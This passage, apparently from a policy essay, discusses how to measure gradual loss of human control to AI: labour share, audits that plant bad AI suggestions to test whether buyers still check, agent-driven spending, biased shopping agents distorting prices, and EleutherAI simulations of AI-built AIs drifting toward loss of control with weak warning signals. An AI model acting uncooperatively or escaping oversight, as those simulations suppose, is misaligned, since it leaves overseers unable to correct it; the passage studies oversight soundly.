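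Labour's share of income is the easiest indicator to use, because governments already publish it. A fall from 60% to 30% would be hard to explain without AI. A smaller fall might have nothing to do with AI, since Autor and his co-authors link an earlier decline to the growth of superstar firms. Labour's share could also stay the same while people lost influence. Suppose a company employs 100 people to buy its supplies, and they gradually come to approve whatever its AI suggests. Their salaries stay the same, so labour's share doesn't change.

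Counting approvals wouldn't show who is making the decisions either. If a company's buyers accept 9,990 of an AI's 10,000 suggestions, the AI may be very good or the buyers may have stopped reading. The company could find out which by slipping in 50 clearly bad suggestions. If the buyers reject 45, they are still checking the AI's work, but if they reject only five, the AI is effectively making the decisions.

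This kind of checking may become scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will keep getting cheaper to use while people's ability to verify its work stays limited, so companies will find it profitable to use systems nobody has checked. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy" in which output rises sharply while human agency declines. Strong economic growth would therefore not be evidence that people were still in charge.

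Figures on AI spending are patchy. The consulting firm McKinsey projected in January 2026 that AI agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending by 2030. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) cites Meta's report that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200, and that ten million Americans downloaded the app in 40 days. These figures don't show how much the AI decided. Someone who asks for a particular pair of boots has already made the decision, while someone who gives an agent $500 a month to run the household has handed over many small ones. A useful statistic would separate purchases the user chose from those the agent chose.

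Prices could become a worse guide to what people want. Hadfield and Koh note that when AIs shop for people, their mistakes may cancel out if the mistakes are independent and each buyer is small. But if millions of people use agents with the same bias toward certain sellers, demand will partly reflect that bias. Prices would then convey less of the scattered knowledge that Hayek valued them for conveying, and officials could learn less from consumer spending about what consumers had chosen.

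Nobody knows what level of any of these measures should cause alarm. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found a related problem when it modelled whether AIs that help build other AIs would stay cooperative. In its simulations, observed misbehaviour was often higher on the paths that led to a loss of control, but the difference was often small, and every good path had a bad one that looked almost the same. EleutherAI says it hasn't built a robust warning system. A government that waited for an unmistakable signal might act too late.

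Officials could also test directly whether people can still take back control. A power company could run its grid for a day with its AI switched off, and a ministry could try replacing the AI that drafts its rules. If the company needed two days to prepare for its first test and two months to prepare for the same test a year later, it would be growing more dependent on the AI, whatever the AI's aims and whoever owned it.
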